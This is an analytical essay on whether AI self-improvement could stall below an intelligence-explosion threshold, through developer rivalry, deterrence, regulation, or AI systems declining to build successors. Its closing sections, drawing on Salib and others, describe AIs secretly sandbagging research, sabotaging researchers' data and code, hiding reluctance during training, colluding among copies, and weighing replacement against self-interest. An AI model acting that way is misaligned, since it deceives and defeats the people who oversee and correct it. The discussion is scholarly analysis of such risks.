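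Tech stocks fell more broadly on 5 November, two days after American voters "overwhelmingly rejected data centers" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. The worst-hit companies included CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips and had already found it harder to borrow as interest rates rose (Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*). Both had lost at least half their value since early October. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the data centre capacity expected in the US in 2028.

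The fall in AI shares isn't evidence about r, because investors were reacting to interest rates, local politics and doubts about profits. When shares fell again on 4 December, they were reacting to OpenAI's sales and Nvidia's late accounts. But Anthropic's shares rose more than 4 percent that day to a record, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. This looks more like investors choosing between rivals than giving up on AI.

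The fall matters to the second premise because competition makes companies want more chips but doesn't create the credit, electricity or building permits needed to supply them. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, while its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. When capacity is short, one developer can expand only by taking chips that another would have used, so competition changes who has the compute without making the total grow faster.

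The second premise has held up well for the richest companies so far, but it depends on investors, suppliers and voters as well as rivals.

### How rivalry could still carry someone across

More of the same spending can't raise r, but developers can also spend on work that changes the loop itself.

One option is to close more loops. At r = 0.9, a software loop needs only a small contribution from chip design to accelerate, if no bottleneck prevents it. Competition gives developers a reason to provide that contribution, since cheaper or better chips are already an advantage. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists other ways in which AI could help improve AI, including better training data and the division of labour among specialised agents. A company may close one of these loops just to have lower costs than its rivals, without aiming for an explosion.

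Competition probably affects automation most directly. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's core business plan is to close the self-improvement loop, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails. OpenAI hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of its rival Thinking Machines Lab, to lead its work on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading American company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI agents take over research and engineering.

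A developer with a hundred thousand agents could still depend on the same few people to choose a research direction. But if it expected a rival to automate that choice first, it would have a strong incentive to try to automate it too. Competition could therefore push the industry past the automation threshold, though not the returns threshold.

The best argument for competition is that developers try different methods. A new approach to AI could have a different r because it would open up a fresh set of ideas. Suppose each new approach has a 5 percent chance of putting r above 1. If ten developers tried ten unrelated approaches, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one would succeed. If all ten tried the same approach, the chance would be 5 percent, the same as for a single developer.

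Close rivals might not spread out like this. A developer that spent a year on a failed alternative could lose many customers to companies that kept improving the usual kind of model. Ten developers would also have to share the available chips, and some ideas might need more than a tenth of the supply for a fair test. Competition would help most if some developers had enough money to take long-term risks.

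Even a successful new approach might bring only a temporary explosion, because in Burtsev's model each approach eventually runs short of improvements. Progress could then come in bursts, each starting with a new approach.

### Where rivalry slows research down

Competition doesn't always increase research. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. As competition increased, innovation rose up to a point and then fell. The pattern held when they used policy changes, such as privatisations and the opening of the European single market, to separate competition's effect on innovation from innovation's effect on competition.

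Their explanation depends on how close the rivals are. Imagine an industry with two firms, where a firm that gets one step ahead earns 10 and the one behind earns nothing. If they are level and competition is weak, they keep prices high and earn 5 each, so getting ahead is worth another 5. If competition is fierce instead, price cuts leave both with nothing, so getting ahead is worth the full 10. Fierce competition therefore makes level firms innovate more to escape it.

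A firm that is behind, by contrast, tries less hard when competition is fierce. Under weak competition, catching up would bring it 5, but under fierce competition it would gain nothing until it also got ahead. As competition gets fiercer, one of the level firms gets ahead sooner and the other takes longer to catch up, so the industry spends more time with one firm behind and discouraged. Past a certain point, the effort lost from firms that are behind outweighs the extra effort from level firms.

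If the leading AI developers are as close as their recent sales suggest, they resemble the level firms, and competition should make them work harder. Companies further back may stop trying to reach the frontier. In the model, a leader stops innovating because the follower can always copy the leader's previous technology and stay within one step. But the model leaves out recursive self-improvement. An AI developer can use its better system to build the next one, which gives a leader a reason to keep innovating, although British patents from the 1970s and 1980s can't show how strong that reason is.

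Thin profits may also matter less to AI developers than to ordinary firms, at least while investors are generous. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If a price war had cut that revenue by a fifth, the amount left after these expenses would have fallen by 44 percent. A company funded only by its sales would have to cut research. But Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account, so it could absorb such a loss for years. A smaller developer that had to borrow could not absorb one for as long. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2002), the earlier version of the economic study, suggests that pressure from debt can also spur firms to innovate, though mainly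 where competition is weak.

Developers need chips as well as money to win customers. Meta has told investors that Muse, its AI agent, needs a lot of compute to run. Suppose a developer's total compute doubles in a year, but the share left for research falls from 50 to 40 percent. Research compute then grows by 60 percent instead of doubling. If that continued, software at r = 0.9 would approach about six doublings a year instead of nine. The research share can't keep falling for long, though, and customers help pay for the next chips. Still, a developer that expects to lose its market this year may give up research that would take three years to produce results.

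Rivals also repeat one another's work. Suppose four developers each have a quarter of the industry's research compute, share nothing, and make the same discoveries separately. If compute doubles every year, each developer's software is two years behind what a joint project would have, because the industry had a quarter of its present compute two years ago. This lag is the same for any r below 1 once growth has settled to a steady rate. Duplication of this kind doesn't change the developers' long-run growth rate or which side of the threshold they are on.

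*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about sharing in general. Writing, printing and digital networks let people build on earlier work without repeating it. Progress can speed up when these gains outweigh the growing effort each new improvement takes.

### Sharing and secrecy

Besides saving time, sharing might make a group of developers self-amplifying even when no member is. This can happen in Burtsev's model, where each developer has its own R and also gets some feedback from the others' improvements.

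Suppose three identical developers each have an R of 0.7, and each also gets 0.2 from each of the other two. The group's R is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.1, so gains amplify as they circulate. If secrecy halves what passes between developers, the group's R falls to 0.9 and gains fade. Nobody's chips, staff or methods have changed. (When developers differ, the group's R is the largest eigenvalue of a table that lists what each gets from every other.)

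Burtsev compares three hypothetical ways to organise AI development. In the closed case, three laboratories share little, and the leader's own R starts at exactly 1. In the open case, every developer starts with R below 1, but developers share a great deal. In the third case, rival blocs of countries put in more effort, but improvements pass between them slowly and unevenly. General AI here means broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and superintelligence means much better performance on the same tasks.

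| | Research effort | Time for an improvement to feed back | Years until general AI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open development | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.4 |

Competition makes the rival blocs work hardest, so they reach general AI first. Because the open developers share their work, they are still the first to reach superintelligence, with a third less effort than the blocs.

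Burtsev chose all the values to illustrate how the model behaves, so these figures aren't forecasts. The three cases differ in effort, delay and starting strength as well as in openness. They show only that sharing could matter more than effort.

The result also depends on what developers share. In Burtsev's model, an improvement at one company makes research at another more productive without using up any of the second company's own ideas. That is why weak loops can combine into a strong one, much as software and chips can. But if all the developers are looking for the same ideas, a shared discovery gives the others better software and also leaves them one fewer easy improvement to find. Under the growth law, complete sharing would then turn the industry into a single loop with more chips and the same r, so it would progress faster but stay below the threshold.

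Real developers probably do some of each. Two companies that are both trying to make training cheaper are likely to find many of the same tricks. But a company that sells a better coding model helps researchers at every company that can buy it, without duplicating their ideas, even if it keeps its training methods completely secret. Competition for customers therefore pushes developers to sell their most useful research tool, while also giving them a reason to hide how they made it. Secrecy would weaken the group's feedback much more if developers kept their best models for their own researchers.

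Secrecy also affects how hard developers try. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, easy copying makes firms that are level with each other put less effort into getting ahead, because the lead won't last. But it also helps followers catch up sooner, and level firms have the strongest reason to innovate. When the amount of competition is the one that most favours innovation, easier copying increases innovation in the model. Better secrecy could therefore make each leading developer work harder while slowing the industry as a whole.

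Secrecy could hold an industry back only so far. In Burtsev's model, the group's R is always at least as high as its strongest member's. If one developer got its own R above 1, by finding a new method or automating the last tasks, its gains would amplify even if it shared nothing.

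## Could rivals hold one another below the threshold?

A single developer whose gains amplify can start an intelligence explosion, so a deliberate plateau requires every capable developer to hold back. Each would have to give up an advantage that a rival might then take. They might do so because they trusted one another, feared attack, or were required to by law.

### How racing erodes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams all try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

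A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill counts for more than cutting corners.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all n teams choose safety level s and one of them then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s · e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

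s = μ/(e · n)

or at full safety, if this comes to more than 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves each one's caution. A team in a crowded race probably won't win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

The table applies their formulas to the case where e = 1 and μ = 2.

| Number of teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
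|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 3 | 33 percent | 50 percent | 53 percent |
| 5 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

Knowledge adds danger because it lets teams work out when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. When everyone knows everything, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team could overtake it by dropping nearly all of its own precautions.

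Extra rivals can make the race safer, however, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent.

In this model somebody always builds the AI, because no team can stay out of the race. The model can therefore show how carelessly rivals might cross a threshold, but not whether they would stop short of it. That assumption also makes knowing about a rival's progress look more harmful than it has to be. In the model, a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by taking more risk, but under an agreement to stop, the same information would let each side check whether the other was complying.

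### When both sides would rather hold back

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add the option of not racing. They consider the US and China deciding whether to pursue artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. Their example has these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
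| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

(They print the two unequal results in the opposite order, but their explanation requires this one.)

Each side does best by holding back if the other does, and by racing if the other races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent, so A needs very little trust in B.

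The result depends heavily on the prize for racing alone. If that prize is V instead of 2, A should hold back only when p is above 1/(11 − V).

| Value of being the only racer (V) | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 percent |
| 6 | 20 percent |
| 9 | 50 percent |
| 9.9 | 91 percent |
| More than 10 | No amount is enough |

If the prize is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each side races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 instead of 10. Leaders only have to believe the prize is that large for this to happen. It may even be enough for B to think that A believes it. B then expects A to race, and races too for fear of being overtaken, even if both would have preferred to hold back.

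Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual case for racing to build it, then racing would also be extremely dangerous. AI would give that advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene, and developers are most likely to lose control of AI when it improves that fast. Rivals who foresaw the advantage would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the project succeeded anyway, the few people in charge of the AI would also have overwhelming power over their own country.

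Suppose a successful race is worth 20 and a disastrous one 0. V is then below 10 only if leaders put the chance of disaster above 50 percent. If success is worth 12, a chance above about 17 percent is enough. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that the prize and the danger rise together, but they take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they can't show that the danger rises enough to bring V below 10. Leaders who expect to control the AI themselves may see the concentration of power as part of the prize.

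One of their own examples shows how rational leaders could still race. The US thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the US doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. The US would hold back only if it were convinced that the chance of China going ahead was below 10 percent.

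Developers just below the returns threshold also have a reason to cheat a little, even if they don't believe in superintelligence. At r = 0.9, 8 percent more research compute is enough to double a software lead, if rivals can't copy it.

### Holding the line by threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rivalry could prevent an intelligence explosion. They expect states to threaten to disable any rival AI project that looks likely to lead to dominance, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the threatened attacks range from hacking foreign data centres to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

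Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend MAIM against its critics. They say its threats are credible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Protecting a project from these threats would take time and money away from the race. MAIM aims to stop a project before it succeeds, so unlike nuclear deterrence, it doesn't depend on retaliation.

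In the payoff table, the threat of sabotage lowers V, the value of being the only racer. If V is 12, no amount of trust makes holding back worthwhile. If a rival has a 50 percent chance of stopping the project and leaving the racer with nothing, V falls to 6, and 20 percent trust is enough.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well keep going. This is right if the state expects to get nothing from holding back. But if each side would get 10 when both hold back, a state that races and fails loses a great deal. The threat of sabotage can therefore protect a bargain that both sides value, but it gives a state that sees no benefit in the bargain little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state has to spend resources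 on defence and reveals its intentions by refusing inspections.

#### Unclear red lines

Critics also say that deterrence can't work unless everyone knows what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the line can be drawn at "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. They add that vague threats can work too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

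But in Burtsev's model, gains can amplify while people are still part of the loop, so a country could cross the threshold for an intelligence explosion without crossing the red line of full autonomy. Automation also rises by degrees, so it isn't obvious at what level another country should attack. Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026 AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

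#### Hidden progress

David Abecassis argues that recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if necessary. Even months or years would give rivals time to act only if they noticed the recursion near its start. It could be hard to notice, because a software loop can run on chips that are already installed, without a new data centre that a state could see from a satellite.

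Spying could reveal more, but Katzke and Futerman point out that rivals who can steal a project's secrets can also keep up with it, which removes much of the point of racing. Rivals who can't steal them have more reason to attack.

#### Escalation

A state with poor intelligence about its rivals might attack too early, or attack a project that was no threat. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this danger and suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing from the leaders. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which trailing countries regularly turned to direct military conflict.

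Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They want states to reduce them by agreeing on red lines, allowing inspections, and using mild sabotage first. This is a fair defence of MAIM compared with an unregulated race, but weaker support for the idea that deterrence could keep the world just below a threshold for long. They claim only that it could delay destabilising projects for some years while states build something more stable.

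MAIM also applies only between states. OpenAI can't threaten to bomb Anthropic's data centres, so if the closest rivals are in the same country, that country's government has to restrain them.

### Proposals for agreement and law

Chan and 21 other researchers published their warning in September 2026 (정, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*). They include the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). They don't think an explosion is certain, but they want governments to be ready to slow or pause AI research.

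Their proposals include auditors inside AI companies, the ability to shut down high-stakes experiments, and a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. They want countries to be able to agree on a slower pace "without fear of falling behind", and to develop the tools for checking compliance in advance. They also ask governments to clarify how deterrence would apply, so that nobody escalates by accident.

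Nobody needs to know r to set a speed limit, and a limit that worked would produce steady growth whether r was 0.9 or 1.2. But someone would have to measure the speed, and METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic's progress has become range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. A company well over a limit of twice the old pace could still find a reasonable calculation that put it under.

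On 23 September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a stricter proposal to ban superintelligence, amid calls from industry and government for a pause, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act at the same time.

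Sanders and Casar's bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". If only the US banned superintelligence, it would be holding back while rivals raced, so the bill also commits the US to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

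The bill, which has not become law, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. This limits capability without mentioning the feedback loop. An AI that was brilliant at improving algorithms but poor at most other things might drive a software explosion without meeting this part of the definition. A ban on recursive self-improvement would address the loop directly. Casar called such a ban a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

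Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement on AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). The proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure and independent checks could help enforce a limit, but countries would still have to agree on one.

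AI companies' safety policies can also depend on their rivals. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, report that companies increasingly focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to some baseline. If the baseline is what competitors have already released, small increases can add up. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each release raises the existing risk by the 10 percent their policies allow. After ten releases, the risk is 2.6 times as high.

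A policy that depends on what rivals do can also support restraint. A company could promise to stop at a certain level of automation for as long as its competitors did the same. Katzke and Futerman note that in a trust dilemma, a credible promise of this kind is enough to make the other side hold back. The promise gives much less protection if a company can drop it on the mere suspicion that a competitor has moved ahead.

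### A limit below a threshold nobody can locate

At Tadepalli's central values, cutting efficiency returns by about 7 percent would bring a software loop down to the threshold. But the 95 percent interval for those returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52. A limit that worked even at the top of that range would have to cut returns by about 60 percent.

If that much margin turned out to be unnecessary, countries or companies would be giving up most of the progress available below the threshold. For example, if the true value of r were 1.07, a 60 percent cut would lower it to about 0.42. With compute doubling every year, software would eventually double only about 0.7 times a year, compared with 19 times at r = 0.95. A competitor that thought the margin was too cautious would have a strong reason to cheat.

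It is also unclear how a government would cut r by a chosen amount. Limits on chips or spending slow progress but don't change r. Regulators would have more success with rules that don't depend on r's exact value.

One such rule would reserve a necessary part of research for people. For example, requiring a fixed human staff to do a tenth of the work would create a last-task stall, whatever the value of r. The rule would still allow a large burst of progress, and it would fail if the human work became a formality, such as approving a thousand experiments a day with one click.

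Another rule would require a minimum time between generations of AI, perhaps six months, to allow for testing. Inspectors could check large training runs more easily than ideas. But progress can still accelerate through larger gains per generation, as Forethought's work on generation time showed, so this rule would work better alongside the first rule.

Either rule needs frequent inspections. Suppose a developer secretly runs a fully automated loop with r = 1.2 and λ = 1, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. After three months its software is about eleven times as efficient as at the start, and after six months almost 600 times. Annual inspections would be useless, because the equation reaches infinity after about nine months. Inspectors also couldn't wait for the acceleration to show up in measurements of progress, since telling r = 1.1 from r = 1 can take about ten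 doublings. They would have to look directly at how the developer used its chips and how much of the research was done by people.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because their example requires very little trust and because a superintelligence project would need huge, visible data centres. But they think arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general, because military and civilian uses look almost the same and AI will spread through the whole economy. They also acknowledge that control would get harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power a superintelligence project needed.

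A plateau just below the threshold has more in common with AI in general. Companies would keep their large data centres, sell very capable models and use AI for most of their research. An illegal self-improvement loop could use the same chips, staff and code as legal work, with only a few human decisions removed.

Inspections could also give away a developer's secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose a country's military secrets. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but an inspector who examines a company's AI research closely enough to rule out a hidden software loop may learn the algorithms that give the company its lead. Developers would need a way to prove who or what was doing the research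 without revealing their discoveries.

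## Would a self-improving system choose to stop?

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that AI might choose not to improve itself, even without threats or inspections to restrain developers, because a system able to build a better one would face the same danger from its successor that people face from AI. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

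If AI chose to stop, progress could stall even with r well above 1 and AI able to do all the research. Chalmers's 2010 analysis of the singularity separates obstacles of capacity, such as diminishing returns, from cases where the capacity exists but nobody uses it. War, a shortage of resources or a lack of motivation could cause the second kind of failure, and Chalmers thinks lack of motivation is the most likely obstacle of all. He mentions that AI might be intelligent enough to realise that creating successors is against its interests, and Salib gives a detailed argument for why creating them would be.

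### Salib's argument

Salib starts from the premises that a highly capable AI could have almost any goal, and that a more capable successor might have different goals and would then compete with its creator for resources or destroy it. He writes of an AI's reasons and fears, but says readers can take these words as metaphors, because the system only has to act as if it had them.

Suppose an AI that makes paper clips trains a successor on a copy of its own objective. If that objective rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the two become rivals for metal. They could share a single objective instead, but training often instils goals that were only correlated with the reward. The first AI may have come to value bending metal into clips, while its successor finds that casting is quicker and comes to value that. The successor is then a failure by the first AI's standards, even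 though it makes more paper clips.

Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect keys and open chests, always with more chests than keys. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, although half were useless. An AI building a successor can't keep it from learning the wrong goal in this way by copying in its own real goals, because training scatters them across billions of parameters that neither people nor AI can yet interpret. Salib concludes that getting an AI to share its builder's goals (alignment) is about as hard for an AI as for people.

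In the third premise, Salib expects AI to become able to recognise this danger first, then to improve itself, and last to align a successor, because each ability seems to require the previous one and more. Most people understand the danger well enough to follow *Terminator 2*, few can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI acquires the abilities in this order, the stall begins just as AI becomes able to replace its designers. There is no similar reason to expect most other obstacles to take effect near that threshold.

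A system that recognises the danger might still take the risk, though. People recognised it and kept building AI, which Salib attributes partly to an arms race.

### Why almost any goal might favour improvement

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that almost every sufficiently powerful AI will try to improve itself. A chess robot that improves its algorithm, for example, will play better chess from then on. Omohundro thinks forbidding such changes is hopeless, because an intelligent system would look for a way around the ban, perhaps by building another agent to make the changes for it.

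But Omohundro accepts much of Salib's case. A change that subtly altered an AI's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He therefore expects AI to study itself and spell out its goals before making changes. The two disagree about whether the AI would then usually decide to go ahead.

Suppose a successor that shares an AI's goals would achieve V times as much of what the AI values as the AI would alone, and a successor that doesn't share them would achieve none of it. If the AI cares only about the average result, it should build the successor whenever it thinks the chance that its goals will carry over is above 1/V.

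| How much more an aligned successor would achieve | Confidence needed to build it |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 91 percent |
| 2 times | 50 percent |
| 10 times | 10 percent |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 percent |

So the danger alone doesn't establish Salib's conclusion. An AI that wants as many paper clips as possible might accept a 99 percent chance of failure for a thousandfold gain. Restraint makes more sense for an AI that dislikes gambles or has a goal it can nearly achieve already, such as keeping one factory running.

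General arguments about goals don't settle which kind of AI developers will build. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an analysis by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who finds that randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards certain choices but don't guarantee them. One bias is towards preserving those desires, which supports Salib's view, and another is towards keeping more options open, which supports Omohundro's. Discussing self-preservation, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that what serves one of an agent's goals may not serve its goals as a whole. The same is true of self-improvement. An AI that valued both good research and its developers' trust might become better at research by secretly rewriting itself, but lose their trust.

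### Three ways to improve

#### Small, checked steps

An AI could edit itself in small steps and undo any that went wrong. If each step makes it 10 percent more capable with a 1 percent risk of altering its goals, 24 steps make it about ten times as capable, with a 79 percent chance that its goals stay the same. That is far above the 10 percent confidence it needs to proceed. If the risk is 10 percent per step, the chance falls to 8 percent and the AI should stay as it is.

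The checks have to catch changes in goals as well as in performance. A system whose goals had changed would have no reason to change them back, so an earlier version would have to do the checking. The gap in ability between the two would grow with every step. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) lists a "parent-child problem" among the difficulties of self-improvement, but thinks that many small optimisations could add up to a mild form of superintelligence.

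The safest steps don't change the AI's trained network. Agents that modify themselves already achieve substantial gains, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). An agent that rewrites only its tools and instructions runs little risk of acquiring new goals. Salib also regards faster hardware as relatively safe, though he suggests that running much faster could itself change an AI's priorities. But gains from better tools alone tend to run out. A cautious AI might therefore keep the weaker feedback loops and give up the stronger one, training new models.

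#### A new successor

Salib's argument is strongest when an AI trains a new model from scratch, because the successor's goals form during training and the AI can't easily inspect them. Even then, the AI might limit what its successors can do instead of refusing to build any.

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models a world in which the strong can take everything from the weak. A paper-clip AI can improve only by creating specialist AIs. It won't switch on a specialist that accumulates power, because that specialist would take all its resources, leaving it unable to make paper clips. But it will switch on research specialists, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. In this model, AI refrains from seizing power while research continues, so its capabilities need not plateau. Gans acknowledges that even the restraint on power could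 disappear if an AI could improve as a single integrated system and keep its original goals.

#### An AI with no say

Today, developers decide whether to train the next model. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, but that doesn't give it a veto over what the company builds. An AI in this position could stop its successor from being built only by refusing the work or secretly doing it badly.

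An AI might also care only about finishing its current task, in which case a successor wouldn't threaten its goals. Salib excludes from his prediction AI tools that have no awareness of their own goals, and warns that people could use them to improve AI. He also says that people could end the plateau by pushing AI to superhuman levels themselves. His prediction therefore covers only AI with both lasting goals and enough control to act on them, a much narrower group than AI that can do research.

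### Replacement

A developer whose AI refused to build a successor could retrain it or use another model. Suppose each sufficiently capable model has a 90 percent chance of refusing. If developers release twenty such models and each model's choice is independent, the chance that all twenty refuse is only 12 percent. Models trained in similar ways might make the same choice, which would raise that chance, but developers who wanted a willing model could then change the training.

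Ordinary training might unintentionally remove a model's reluctance to help build its successor. A model that did worse on AI research tasks whenever its work would help a successor would score lower, and training favours behaviour that scores higher. But training could also favour a model that hid its reluctance during training.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) cites Nick Bostrom's observation that if people severely limit one system's intelligence, another system could still trigger an intelligence explosion. The same would be true if an AI limited itself. A race between developers makes it more likely that another system will trigger one.

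Chalmers considers the objection that one AI with a strong desire to create greater AI would be enough to keep self-improvement going. He thinks this is probably right if that AI comes first, but if more cautious systems already exist, they may be powerful enough to stop it. Selection therefore favours AIs that are willing to build successors only while reluctant ones can't interfere.

A reluctant AI may also do better to build a successor that might share its goals than to wait for its developer to replace it. Suppose it sees a 90 percent chance that its developer will replace it with a model that will achieve nothing it values. Holding back is then worth only a tenth as much, so the confidence it needs that a tenfold better successor will share its goals falls from 10 percent to 1 percent.

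### When AIs could coordinate

Salib thinks AIs could resist such pressure together more easily than people can. At first, only a few systems may be capable of self-improvement. They might show one another their code to prove what they intend to do, and exact copies could predict one another's choices.

Coordinating a refusal seems easiest among copies of one model. If a company runs a hundred thousand copies, a reason for one to refuse is probably a reason for all of them. But exact copies can still have conflicting interests. Salib points out that if each copy's goal is to bend as much metal as possible *itself*, every other copy is a competitor. Coordination between different companies' models would be harder still, because they would have to verify one another's goals.

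That would require them to interpret one another's parameters, which Salib acknowledges may be hard. Interpreting parameters is also much of what an AI needs to do to check a successor, so the ability that would let different AIs trust one another could remove their main reason for restraint. Omohundro describes another way to commit, in which an AI adds a desire for retaliation to its goals and reveals this to its rivals. That works only if the rivals can tell that the new goal is real.

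Even if AIs made a pact and kept it, they would still have to stop people from building the next system. Salib suggests that AIs might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or produce false results that lead to dead ends. This could look like ideas getting harder to find, and researchers might measure a low r without realizing that sabotage had caused it.

### When the successor problem is solved

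Salib expects the pause to end when AI can align its successors, and thinks that could take a long time because the AI would have only human-level ability to solve the problem. But a developer can run huge numbers of human-level AIs. If alignment would take people thirty years, and AI could do the research thirty times as fast, the pause would last one year. Salib notes that millions of cooperating copies might amount to a superintelligence.

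The solution need not be complete either. It only has to raise an AI's confidence above the level at which building a successor becomes worthwhile. An AI might also avoid the problem of interpreting today's networks by designing a more comprehensible kind of AI, a possibility raised in If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*

The plateau would end if either people or AI solved alignment. If people solved it first, developers could continue with less fear of the systems they build. If AI solved it first, its successors would share its goals, which might not be those of people. The plateau could last indefinitely only if alignment stayed unsolved and reluctant AIs could prevent everyone else from going ahead.

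### The evidence so far

Salib points out that GPT-4 could readily explain the risk that a more capable AI poses to its creator. But a model can explain an argument it learned from its training data without acting on it.

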